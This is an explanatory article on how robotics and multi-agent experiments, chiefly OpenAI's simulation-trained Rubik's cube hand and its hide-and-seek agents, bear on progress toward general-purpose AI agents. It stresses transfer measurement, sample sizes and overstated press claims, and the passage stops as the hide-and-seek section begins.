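# Evidence from robotics and multi-agent experiments on progress toward general-purpose AI agents

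## What a general-purpose agent is and how transfer is measured

A general-purpose agent is an AI system that pursues goals across many unrelated tasks and settings, including ones it was not trained on. Chess programs and parcel-sorting robot arms do not qualify, however well they perform. Since the late 2010s, laboratories have presented robotics and game-playing results as steps toward such an agent. The best known are a robot hand that learned in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube and a group of simulated players that discovered tool use while playing hide-and-seek. Whether such results are steps toward generality depends largely on transfer, which means better performance or faster learning on one task because of training on another.

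In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade generality from G.0, no ability in any domain, to G.5, the whole range of human cognitive tasks. They place the Go program AlphaGo at G.1 for its single speciality, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2 for a bundle of related driving tasks, and the 2022 chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3 for working across several domains. The chatbot ranks above the car because the scale measures breadth over cognitive work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build on an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, who reserve the word "general" for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. Neither scale is well suited to grading a robot that could do any manual job in any house.

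### Skill, robustness and the ability to acquire new tasks

A public demonstration can show that a system is skilled at one task, that its skill is robust to variations of the task, or that it can learn new tasks. Viewers tend to treat these as the same thing, which is mostly reasonable when judging people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that this inference from skill to general ability fails for machines, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of training data. His extreme case is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one and returns the stored response. Given unlimited data, it could master any video game without being any better prepared for the next one.

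His real example was OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably. The system was highly skilled but not robust, and the matches did not test whether it could learn new tasks.

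Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tests depart from the training. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that nobody told them about in advance, the more intelligent one is whichever ends up more skilled. He also gave the departure from training a formula. Let T be the shortest program that performs optimally on the training situations and S the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test. Then

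generalization difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

where H(S) is the length of the shortest program that produces S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it has T to work from. A value of zero means that the training solution already passes the test. A value near one means that it is almost no help. No general procedure can compute these lengths exactly, so the formula is more useful for thinking about tests than for scoring robots.

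This view implies that the test tasks should be new to the developers as well as to the system. A team that knows which objects will be on the table can prepare for them, deliberately or not. For household robots, Chollet mentions a test he credits to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which the robot has to enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

Not everyone accepts the definition, and Chollet did not present it as the only correct one. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a sign of it. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out the opposite view, that what a system can do matters and the process behind it is secondary. This is surely right for a factory that needs one product packed. It is less convincing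 for a general-purpose agent, whose list of tasks is open-ended, because nobody can train it in advance for a task that nobody has thought of. Still, if training data became cheap enough to cover nearly every job worth doing, the skill gained from that data might be all that anyone needed.

### How the agents learn

The learned part of an agent is its policy, a function that turns what the agent observes into its next action. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy trained at OpenAI to rotate a block on the palm of a five-fingered robot hand. Its inputs are the positions of the fingertips and the block, and the rotation the block still needs to reach its target. About twelve times a second, the policy outputs small changes to the joint angles, choosing each from eleven possible values.

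The OpenAI team used reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. At each step the hand's reward was d(t) − d(t+1), the amount by which the angle between the block and its target had shrunk. Reaching the target added 5 points and dropping the block subtracted 20. The policy arrived at several grasps that people use, although the reward had no terms for fingers or grips. This is a small case of emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that is not directly rewarded.

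Most recent robot models learn by imitation instead. A person steers the robot through a task, usually by remote control, and the policy learns from these recorded demonstrations to output what the person did in similar circumstances. This method is called behaviour cloning. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, states that hundreds to thousands of recordings can produce complex behaviour on one task. Such policies remain brittle when the task or the surroundings differ from the recordings.

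Learning by trial and error takes millions of attempts, far too many for a physical robot, so researchers often train in simulation, where many copies of a computer model of the robot and its surroundings can run at once. The OpenAI cluster generated roughly two years of simulated experience every hour. The policy must then work on the real robot, even though it learned from a simulator that contains errors. This step is called sim-to-real transfer.

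### A ladder of transfer

"It generalizes" can mean almost anything in robotics. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, brought some order to the word. They describe a task by its range of starting arrangements, its written instruction and its test of success. A variation can then alter what the robot sees, what the instruction says, what movement the task requires, or some combination of these. Within those categories they list 22 more specific kinds of change. Six broad steps cover most of the claims that laboratories make:

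| What is new | Example | What differs for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | The carrot lies elsewhere on the counter | The reach |
| Objects | A zucchini takes the carrot's place | Appearance, name and grip |
| Rooms | Another sink, a higher worktop, more clutter | The images, and often the movements |
| Instructions | "Put the orange object on the plate" | The words, with the same movement |
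| Tasks | "Rotate the bottle" after training to pick it up | The movement itself |
| Robot bodies | Another arm or gripper | The commands that produce a given movement |

This order is approximate. A robot that works well in an unfamiliar room can still fail when an instruction is reworded. A real move to a new house also changes several things at once, whereas Gao and colleagues mostly varied one at a time.

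Trials by Gao and colleagues suggest that a robot model's success with one category of change to a task predicts little about its success with others. They tested three openly available vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The 885 trials covered four basic tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and 55 variations of them. The models struggled with most kinds of change. They generally coped better with purely visual changes than with changes that required new movement, but a shifted camera was an exception. The average correlation between models' success on one kind of change and on another was 0.84 within the purely visual category and 0.02 between categories. These figures are imprecise because they come from only a few models, but they do not support treating success with a new tablecloth as evidence about new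 tasks.

### Zero-shot tests, fine-tuning and the baseline

Researchers measure transfer in two main ways. In a zero-shot test, the system attempts a task with no further training for it. In a fine-tuning test, researchers train the system further on a small amount of data for the new task and measure how well or how quickly it learns. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual reasons for fine-tuning: it needs relatively little new data, fits a model to a particular robot or setting, and makes movements more precise.

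How transfer is measured matters. *RoboCasa365* (2026) describes a large set of simulated kitchens in which researchers trained a model on many household tasks and tested it on 50. Without fine-tuning, it scored over 40% on short, single-step tasks and very poorly on tasks that combine several steps. The short tasks had all appeared in the earlier training data, so the 40% is not evidence about new tasks. The term "zero-shot" also needs careful reading. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data*, apply it to a model that had never trained on robot data, but at test time the model receives up to 1,000 examples from the robot before predicting its actions. They state this openly in a footnote, but a headline would probably leave it out.

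A fine-tuned model's result means little without a from-scratch baseline, a model trained on the same task and data but with no earlier training. If the baseline does equally well, the test shows no benefit from the earlier training. A success rate alone is not enough to show a benefit, because it also depends on how difficult the designers made the test. The TRI team aimed for tasks on which policies would succeed about half the time, and treated the difference between policies as the main result. The policies ran in random order, and the people scoring the robots did not know which policy was running.

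The survey *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the common ways to express the difference. Jumpstart is performance on the new task before any practice on it. Asymptotic performance is the level at which performance settles. Time to threshold is the amount of practice needed to reach a chosen score.

Suppose a laboratory trains an agent on a collection of games and then gives it a new one. The agent reaches an 80% success rate after 1,000 episodes (attempts from start to finish), while an agent without that training takes 1,200. This result would be weak evidence for a claim that the first agent transfers what it has learned, though the claim might be true.

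Pretraining reduced the number of episodes the agent needed to learn the new game by one sixth, from 1,200 to 1,000, so the agent still had to learn most of the solution in the new game. What it carried over may have been useful but generic, such as the ability to move without bumping into walls.

The saving might also be luck. Reinforcement learning starts from random settings, so two runs of the same program can learn at different speeds. If fresh agents took from 950 to 1,450 episodes depending on the run, a single pretrained agent that took 1,000 would be within the normal range. Researchers usually address this by repeating the training from several random starting points and combining the results, as in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that share experience. Repeating the training is expensive for large models. Even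 the TRI team's careful statistics describe particular trained policies and leave out the variation between training runs.

Narvekar and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, call it weak transfer when researchers leave the agent's earlier training out of the comparison, and strong transfer when they count it. If the agent had already played 10,000 episodes of other games, its total would be 11,000 episodes, against 1,200 for an agent trained from scratch, and it would have to save 200 episodes on each of 50 new games to break even. Leaving out the earlier training is reasonable if many people will reuse the same agent, but less so if the question is how efficiently the agent learns.

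Finally, the 80% threshold is arbitrary, and a lead at that score can vanish or reverse at 90%. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained model on data from individual robots. It outperformed a fresh model, trained from scratch, when data were scarce, but on some datasets the fresh model overtook it after as few as 1,000 to 5,000 examples. *MorphIK* (2026) pretrained a model to calculate the joint angles a robot needs to put its hand in a given place, then fine-tuned it separately for eight real robots. The fine-tuned models stayed ahead of fresh ones throughout the experiment, but their lead shrank with training. The researchers concluded that pretraining gave a strong head start but did not enable anything that a fresh model could not learn.

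Stronger evidence would be a high score on the first attempt, or a large reduction in the data needed that recurs across unrelated tasks and repeated runs. The TRI result partly meets this standard. On five complex simulated tasks that were not in the earlier training, its fine-tuned models needed less than 30% as much data as models trained from scratch to reach similar performance. On a physical task, setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the data outperformed one trained from scratch on all of it.

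### Why researchers looked to hands and to games

Robot hands looked informative because they are hard to control and to simulate. The Shadow Dexterous Hand that OpenAI used has 24 degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways to move, and pairs of tendons pull on its joints. It had been on sale since 2005 without wide adoption, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of controlling it. Contact is the hardest part to simulate. Their simulator treated surfaces as rigid, although real fingertips deform, and it turned the joints directly instead of pulling tendons. A policy that works on the physical hand has therefore coped with inaccuracies in its simulated training, which is real evidence of robustness. The team also used, without modification, the same reinforcement learning system that had trained OpenAI Five to play Dota. This shows that the training method is broad,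 though each policy it produced could do only one job.

Researchers were also drawn to games with several agents because the agents create new problems for each other. An agent alone in a fixed environment runs out of things to learn, so researchers have to keep building new environments. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) call this bottleneck the "problem problem". They imagine a solitary player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player finds the best plan, which is to line the edge of the board, there is nothing more to discover. Adding an opponent with white stones turns the game into Go. As each player improves, the other faces a new problem that no designer had to write. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.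 Researchers often produce one through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Hide-and-seek later became the best-known case.

Competing agents do not always keep creating new challenges for each other. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, each strategy loses to another, so the agents can cycle through the same few challenges. Agents that forget old strategies can do the same in richer games, so successful self-play systems usually keep a large and varied stock of past opponents. Go and chess seem to supply new problems for a very long time, but each game's problems all arise under one set of rules. Chollet observed in 2019 that AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had, as far as he knew, found no application outside board games.

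## A robot hand trained in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube

In July 2018, OpenAI announced that a robot hand trained only in simulation could turn a block to any orientation its operators requested. In October 2019, it announced that the hand could solve a Rubik's cube. OpenAI wrote that training a hand to do such complex tasks would lay the foundation for general-purpose robots. Much of the public argument that followed was about the word "solve". The two projects are more useful as a test of transfer from simulation to a physical robot, because the researchers trained several policies with different amounts of variation in the simulator and ran each on the physical hand.

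The project began in May 2017, and by July a simulated hand could solve the cube. The physical hand took another 27 months, which suggests that the difficulty lay in getting the physical hand to do what the simulated one could.

### The solver, the policy and the sensors

The list of moves for solving the cube came from ordinary software, an existing solver called Kociemba's algorithm. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues explain in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) that their research problem was sensing and control.

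The learned policy carried out the moves one at a time but did not choose which face to turn. Each instruction was either a rotation (a quarter turn of the top face) or a flip (turning the whole cube so that another face is on top). The team had found the top face far easier to turn than the others, so a move on any other face became a flip followed by a rotation. The policy was a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory that changes at every step.

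The policy relied on measurements of the fingertips and the cube. A separate neural network estimated the cube's position and orientation from images taken by three cameras, while a motion-capture system tracked small lights on the five fingertips. In most tests, the angles of the six faces came from the cube itself, a Bluetooth toy called the Giiker cube that the team had rebuilt with finer sensors, accurate to roughly 5 degrees. In one set of tests, the face angles came from the camera images instead. The team cut a corner off each centre sticker for these tests, because an intact sticker looks the same to the network after every quarter turn.

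The researchers did not use the hand's touch sensors. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain that the fingertip readings depended on air pressure and temperature as well as contact, and would have been hard to simulate. They generally gave the policy a few signals that the simulator could reproduce well.

### The block in 2018

A policy can come to depend on its simulator's errors. To prevent this, the OpenAI team used domain randomization, varying the simulator's physics and appearance during training so that the policy would tolerate differences between the simulator and the real world. For the block, engineers chose the ranges by hand. In each training episode the simulator drew a surface friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times the standard value, masses between 0.5 and 1.5 times, and block dimensions within 5%. It also tilted gravity slightly, delayed some of the hand's movements, pushed the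 block with small random forces and occasionally froze a fingertip marker, as the real tracking system sometimes did.

In the test on the robot, the hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) reports a median of 13 targets in a row when motion tracking located the block and 11.5 when cameras did. A policy trained without randomization had a median of zero and a best run of six. This difference is the basic evidence that randomization works. Randomization also increased the simulated experience needed to reach similar performance, from about 3 years in one fixed simulation to about 100 years across randomized ones.

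Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, said in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* that she would not have imagined the method could work.

The team then printed an octagonal prism and trained a new policy for it, using the randomization settings designed for the block, and the policy performed well. A policy for a sphere managed only a few successes in a row, perhaps because the settings did not vary how objects roll. So the engineers' settings transferred from block to prism, but this experiment did not test whether the block policy itself could handle a prism, which matters more for generality.

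### Letting performance set the ranges

Hand-picked ranges need a lot of adjustment. If they are too narrow the policy fails on the robot, and if they are too wide it may never learn at all. The main technical contribution of the cube project was automatic domain randomization (ADR), an algorithm that sets the ranges during training. For the control policy it works as follows:

1. Training starts in a single simulated environment, in which each parameter has a value calibrated to the real hand. Every range has zero width.
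2. About half the time, the algorithm tests the policy at the edge of a range. It picks one parameter at random, such as friction, and fixes it at the lowest or highest value currently allowed. It draws all the other parameters at random from their own ranges, then counts how many targets the policy reaches.
3. Once it has 240 results for the same edge, it averages them. If the average is 20 targets or more, it moves the edge outward by a small fixed step. If the average is 10 or fewer, it moves the edge inward. Otherwise the edge stays put.
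4. The rest of the time, the algorithm draws every parameter from within its range and the policy trains in the resulting environment. The edge tests also serve as training data.

The cycle repeats throughout training, so the problem gets harder whenever the policy improves. Testing at the edges of a range makes this possible, because success in the middle gives little indication of whether the range could be wider.

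Akkaya and colleagues needed a single number for how much variation a policy had faced. For d parameters, each drawn uniformly between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, they used

entropy = (1/d) × Σ log(U − L)

which is the average logarithm of the widths of the ranges. An increase of about 0.7 means that a typical range has doubled in width. By the end of training, the ranges had gone well beyond what the engineers had dared to set by hand. The block's size varied by about 16% in either direction instead of 5%, and gravity ran from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, where the Earth's is 9.8.

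Widening the ranges gradually seems to matter, as well as how wide they become. In simulation, the team trained new policies from scratch with the ranges fixed at various levels that ADR had reached. All of them learned more slowly than a policy whose ranges grew, and the wider the fixed ranges, the slower the learning.

The camera network provides the clearest evidence that randomization helps. When trained on simulated images with fixed lighting, colours and camera positions, it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees on simulated images and by 129 degrees on real ones, too much to be useful. With randomization, the error rose slightly on simulated images, to 6.5 degrees, but fell to 7.8 degrees on real ones.

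### Simulated scores and real ones

Akkaya and colleagues used the earlier block-turning task to compare ways of training the control policy, since it needs less computing than the cube. They ran each policy 500 times in simulation and 10 times on the robot, capping each run at 50 consecutive successes. The figures after ± are standard errors, which measure how much a mean might shift if someone repeated the ten runs.

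| Policy | Mean in simulation | Mean on the robot | Median on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as first reported | 43.4 | 18.8 ± 5.4 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, rerun on the altered setup | 33.8 | 4.0 ± 1.7 | 2 |
| New policy, hand-tuned ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 1 |
| ADR, small | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 11.5 |
| ADR, XL | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 12.5 |
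| ADR, XXL | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 42 |

The fair comparison is between the hand-tuned policy and the large ADR policy, which had the same network design and settings and each trained for just under 14 days. In simulation, the hand-tuned policy scored slightly higher, 42.5 against 40.5, as expected, since the test used the kind of environments it had trained in. The ranking reversed on the robot, where the hand-tuned policy managed 2.7 successes and the ADR policy 13.3.

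The difference between the hand-tuned policy's 2.7 and the XXL policy's 32.0 cannot all be attributed to ADR, because the XXL policy also trained for much longer on more computers. The improvement over the 2018 result could plausibly be due to chance. The means are 18.8 and 32.0, with ten runs each, and the standard error of the 13.2 gap is about 8.4.

The rerun of the 2018 policy is perhaps the most informative row in the table. The team used the same trained network in the same laboratory on the same model of hand, but a year of ordinary maintenance and upgrades had included rebuilding the cage, extending the rubber on the fingertips, changing a pulley in the wrist and adjusting the motors' force limits. The policy's mean fell from 18.8 to 4.0, even though it had been trained to tolerate variation in friction, mass and size. Akkaya and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the physical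 setup and the simulation, which seems right, although they did not test the changes one by one.

This also explains why the new hand-tuned policy did so badly. Its ranges dated from 2018, and nobody had readjusted them for the altered hand. With a few more months of work, a team might have brought it back up to about 18.8. The comparison supports the claim that ADR can replace those months of adjustment, but it is weaker evidence that ADR beats careful adjustment.

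The simulator's accuracy still mattered with ADR, although OpenAI's blog post described the method as freeing the team from needing an accurate model of the world. Before the cube trials, the researchers had improved their model of how the finger joints move together. They tested the change on a simplified cube with only two turning faces. A policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 face rotations on the robot, and one trained in the new simulator averaged 14.3. Each policy had ten trials, and the results varied widely.

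### Ten attempts at the cube

The cube policy trained for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. During training, the researchers improved the simulator, the algorithm and the network's design. When a change would have meant starting again, they trained the new network to copy the old one and continued from there.

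For the measured trials, the team gave the hand a solved cube to scramble, because a person can easily check that a cube is solved but may make mistakes when scrambling one. Scrambling and solving are almost equally difficult for the fingers. Every trial used the same sequence from the official competition scrambling program, with 26 face rotations and 17 flips, or 43 steps. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent more than 128 seconds on one step, or completed 50 steps, the last seven of which went back through the sequence.

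| Policy | Source of face angles | Mean steps | Half the sequence | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, XL | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR, XXL | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ADR, XXL | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

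The success rates that OpenAI publicized come from the fourth row: 60% for scrambles that take 15 rotations to undo, and 20% for those that take 26. No position of the cube needs more than 26 quarter turns and only a handful need that many, so nearly all solutions would be somewhat shorter than the 26-rotation test. The policies in the first two rows, which trained for equal time, both failed completely. Success on the cube came only after months of training with ADR, and no hand-tuned policy trained on that scale, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the success was due to the method and how much to the additional computing.

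Two successes out of ten is very little to base a percentage on. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For an observed rate p in n trials it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Putting in p = 0.2 and n = 10 gives about 6% to 51%. The hand might complete the full sequence half the time, or one time in seventeen. For the 60% figure the interval runs from about 31% to 83%. Even these ranges cover only repeated attempts at the same sequence with the same hand. Another scramble, or another hand from the same factory, would add uncertainty that ten repetitions cannot measure.

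Akkaya and colleagues printed the results of every trial, which show how fragile the headline percentages are. The XXL policy completed 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5 steps. Half the sequence counted as 22 steps, so six trials succeeded, two of them with no steps to spare. A threshold of 23 steps would have lowered the success rate from 60% to 40%, and a threshold of 21 would have raised it to 70%. The trial that stopped at 42 was one step short of a full solve.

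The hand appears more dexterous than "20%" suggests. Over the ten trials it completed 268 steps and failed at 8, a success rate of about 97% per step. If every step had that chance of success, the hand would complete all 43 steps a little over a quarter of the time. To complete them in nine attempts out of ten, it would need to succeed at about 99.8% of steps. Even a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long task, so a robot can look very capable in a short video and still be unable to finish a job.

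The hand was also slow. At its average speed of about 12 seconds per rotation and 6.5 seconds per flip, the full sequence would take about seven minutes.

### The glove and the giraffe

The researchers also interfered with the hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, threw a blanket over the hand and cube, and prodded the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. None of this had been part of the training. The policy could still carry out several rotations and flips under every condition.

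The tests in which the hand was disturbed or impeded were the most memorable part of OpenAI's video, and they suggest real robustness. But Akkaya and colleagues state that they did not quantify these tests, so it is unknown how much worse the hand performed. MIT Technology Review reported that the hand had solved the cube in a glove and with its fingers bound, which is more than the paper claims. The 2018 policy, by contrast, lost most of its performance after changes to the hand that sound milder than a rubber glove. ADR probably helped the newer policy here, but a count of successes with the glove on would have been better evidence than the video.

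### Learning during a trial

Wider variation in a simulator could help on a real hand by leading the policy to a cautious way of moving that works everywhere. Akkaya and colleagues instead expected the network to learn a procedure for identifying its kind of environment from the first few movements, because a network of limited size cannot memorize a separate solution for each of a vast number of environments. The network's trained weights stay fixed during a trial, so it has to keep anything it learns about the particular hand and cube in its memory.

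They tested this with 10,000 simulated trials, since the real hand was too slow for experiments of this size. In each trial, the policy performed 50 flips in a row and no other moves. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones settled at about 4 seconds. This speedup alone is weak evidence of learning, because each trial began with the cube in a random and often awkward position, which may have slowed the early flips.

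Erasing the policy's memory mid-trial was a better test. The next flip took noticeably longer, even though the simulated hand, cube and physics had not changed, and then flip times fell again. The slowdown was smaller than at the start of the trial, presumably because the cube was already sitting well in the hand. The memory had therefore held something useful, which the policy could acquire again.

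In other runs the researchers did not wipe the memory but changed the physics or disabled a randomly chosen joint. Changing the physics caused more failures than wiping the memory did, and Akkaya and colleagues suggest this was because the policy was still making movements suited to the old physics. After losing a joint, the policy failed more often and then gradually recovered some of its performance, but it never reached the level of an intact hand. It also never quite matched runs in which the joint had been broken from the start, possibly because the memory still held information about a working joint.

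In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small separate network to predict, from the policy's memory alone, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were no better than chance at the start of a trial, but within seconds they were right more than 80% of the time. Predictions of the cube's mass were right only 50% to 60% of the time, plausibly because mass matters less to a hand that turns the cube slowly and deliberately. The researchers had not trained the policy to record either quantity. The memory also held more information when training was more varied. For block-turning policies, accuracy in predicting size rose from 68% for the smallest ADR policy to 83% for the XL one.

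Together, these experiments are good evidence that the policy adapted during a trial. OpenAI called this "emergent meta-learning", or learning to learn, and described meta-learning as a prerequisite for general-purpose systems. The paper defines the term much more narrowly. Each policy trained on one task, and during a trial it learned how its surroundings responded to its movements. Engineers already called this online system identification. In Chollet's terms from the previous section, the policy adapted efficiently to a new version of a known task but did not acquire a new skill. It could work out the size of a Rubik's cube in five seconds, but it had no means of learning a different task, such as unscrewing a jar.

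### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for AI, published a list of objections within days. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports that Marcus thought the work impressive but mischaracterized. He objected mainly that the title implied the network had worked out the solution, when a conventional algorithm had done so. He would have preferred a title such as "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

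Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called the criticism "bad faith", according to The Next Web, and Marcus replied that it was factual. *Timeline & Review of OpenAI's Robotic Hand Project* (2019), on the blog of the computer supplier Exxact, gave a more substantial answer, pointing out that OpenAI had named Kociemba's algorithm prominently in both its paper and its post. Other researchers had used the same wording for similar work, and learned systems that can choose the moves already existed.

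OpenAI disclosed the solver, but some people still misunderstood. The Washington Post ran a headline saying the hand had learned to solve the cube on its own, "Just Like A Human". In *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, Liang and Kurenkov noted that OpenAI tended to share work with journalists before most researchers had seen it, so press coverage appeared on the day of release. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University liked the research but objected to what he called "weapons-grade" press releases.

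The hand's reliance on a solver is a minor criticism of the robotics, since choosing the moves was the easy part for a computer. It is a stronger objection to the idea that the hand was a step toward a general-purpose agent. Such an agent has to work out what to do as well as how to do it, and here the researchers had a solver choose the moves.

Marcus also objected to the low success rate. OpenAI had published both percentages in its post, and added that if the cube fell, a person could put it back and the hand would carry on. Exxact similarly argued that a drop need not end an attempt, because people solving a cube one-handed often steady it on the table. That is fair for a plastic cube, but a drop matters more when the object is fragile, such as a glass. Exxact was more concerned about the small number of trials and the single fixed sequence, which are indeed the more serious weaknesses.

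Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics team, told Marcus that results without sensors in the cube existed but were weaker, and that the vision system was the limitation. Marcus answered that the success rate on full scrambles without sensors was zero. "Not true Gary", Zaremba replied. The published results support Marcus, since the camera-only system completed no full sequence in ten trials. Zaremba may have been thinking of the half sequence, which that system completed twice, or of runs outside the ten. Zero out of ten is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%. The mean number of steps is more informative because it uses every trial, and it fell by more than half without the sensors, from 26.8 to 12.8. OpenAI had shown that the hand could complete a full sequence when special equipment reported the state of the cube, but not yet that it could do so with cameras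 alone.

*Cube Controversy*, a short commentary on the dispute, raises the objection most relevant to generality, which is that after thousands of years of simulated practice the robot could do nothing except manipulate the puzzle. Purpose-built machines were already far better at that. Wiltz mentions one from MIT that solves the cube in 0.38 seconds. The case for the hand therefore depends on what else the method could do.

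Marcin Andrychowicz of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that a Rubik's cube is one of the most complicated rigid objects there are, so other objects should not be much harder. He was confident that the method could also train robots for tasks with several objects or soft ones. Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, saw two isolated tasks with some shared components and "a huge amount of engineering" to make each one work. He added that a cleaning robot would meet more kinds of mop, spill and floor than anyone could reasonably simulate. Kaelbling questioned starting from scratch, since a person who has never used a whisk does not have to relearn how to move an arm.

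They disagree about how much work the next task would take. If each new task took less work than the last, Andrychowicz would have been largely right, even though each policy did only one thing. The project's evidence is mixed. Going from the block to the prism required a new training run and no new randomization settings, but going from the block to the cube took most of fifteen months, a new algorithm, a better model of the hand and custom electronics, and the resulting paper had 18 authors. Soft objects would have been a further test, but OpenAI later closed the robotics group. Treating the cube as a first step toward handling mops and working in kitchens would assume that the remaining steps are of the same kind, an inference that critics of AI call the first-step fallacy.

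### Simulation-trained hands since then

Training now takes less computing. *DeXtreme* (2022) reports that policies trained with ADR for 2.5 days on eight graphics processors could turn a block in a real hand, whereas OpenAI needed two weeks to several months for the same kind of task. DeXtreme used a different hand, the Allegro, and a different physics simulator, so the successes of the two systems are not directly comparable. Still, the saving in computing is large enough that a university laboratory could run such experiments.

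According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a system called Visual Dexterity can turn objects of unfamiliar shapes with the hand facing downward, where a loose grip would drop the object. A teacher policy learns in simulation, and a student policy learns to imitate it using only a cloud of points that represents the object's visible surface. A single policy handles shapes it did not train on, an ability the 2018 prism experiment did not test.

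Other recent work in the survey tries to compensate for inaccurate simulators. One group lets the robot collect data about its own movements and trains a neural network to predict how each joint behaves on the real robot. Another randomizes a photorealistic 3D model of the scene, so that a policy can turn objects under difficult lighting with an ordinary camera. The touch sensors that OpenAI set aside have also become usable. With fast touch simulation and careful motor calibration, a policy trained in simulation could control its grip force on a real hand without further training. Reinforcement learning in simulation remains the main method for turning objects in the hand and controlling force, because people find these skills hard to demonstrate by steering a robot.

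In May 2026 the start-up Genesis AI released a video in which its robotic hands crack eggs, chop vegetables, tape wires and solve a Rubik's cube. Koetsier's *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast* reports that the hands "supposedly" did all of this autonomously and at normal speed, a company claim that has not been verified. If it is accurate, one pair of hands doing such different jobs would be a considerable advance on OpenAI's. However, OpenAI published its eight failures, while a video of successes cannot establish a success rate.

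Language models are now reducing some of the engineering that Berenson complained about. In a system called Eureka, a language model writes the reward function for a task, tests it in simulation and revises it. The survey reports that these rewards outperformed those of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments, and that with them a simulated version of the hand OpenAI had used learned to spin a pen. A successor, DrEureka, also chooses the randomization ranges, and matches human-designed settings for dexterous manipulation. At least in these cases, much of what the OpenAI team had to do manually for each task can therefore be automated. But each skill still needs its own reward and training run, and the hand doesn't apply what it learned on one task to the next.

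## Tool use that arises when simulated agents compete at hide-and-seek

In September 2019, OpenAI published an experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek against each other hundreds of millions of times. The agents earned reward only for staying out of sight or for keeping the other team in view, but they learned to build forts from boxes and to use ramps to break into them. OpenAI suggested that agents adapting to one another "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior".

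Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe the work in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Unlike the cube team, they also tested whether the trained agents could use their abilities for other tasks.

### The game

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a square arena inside a physics simulator. The simulator generates a new layout every time, with fixed walls and rooms, up to nine movable boxes and up to two ramps. The boxes are too tall to climb without a ramp. The seekers cannot move for the first 96 of the game's 240 steps, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena.

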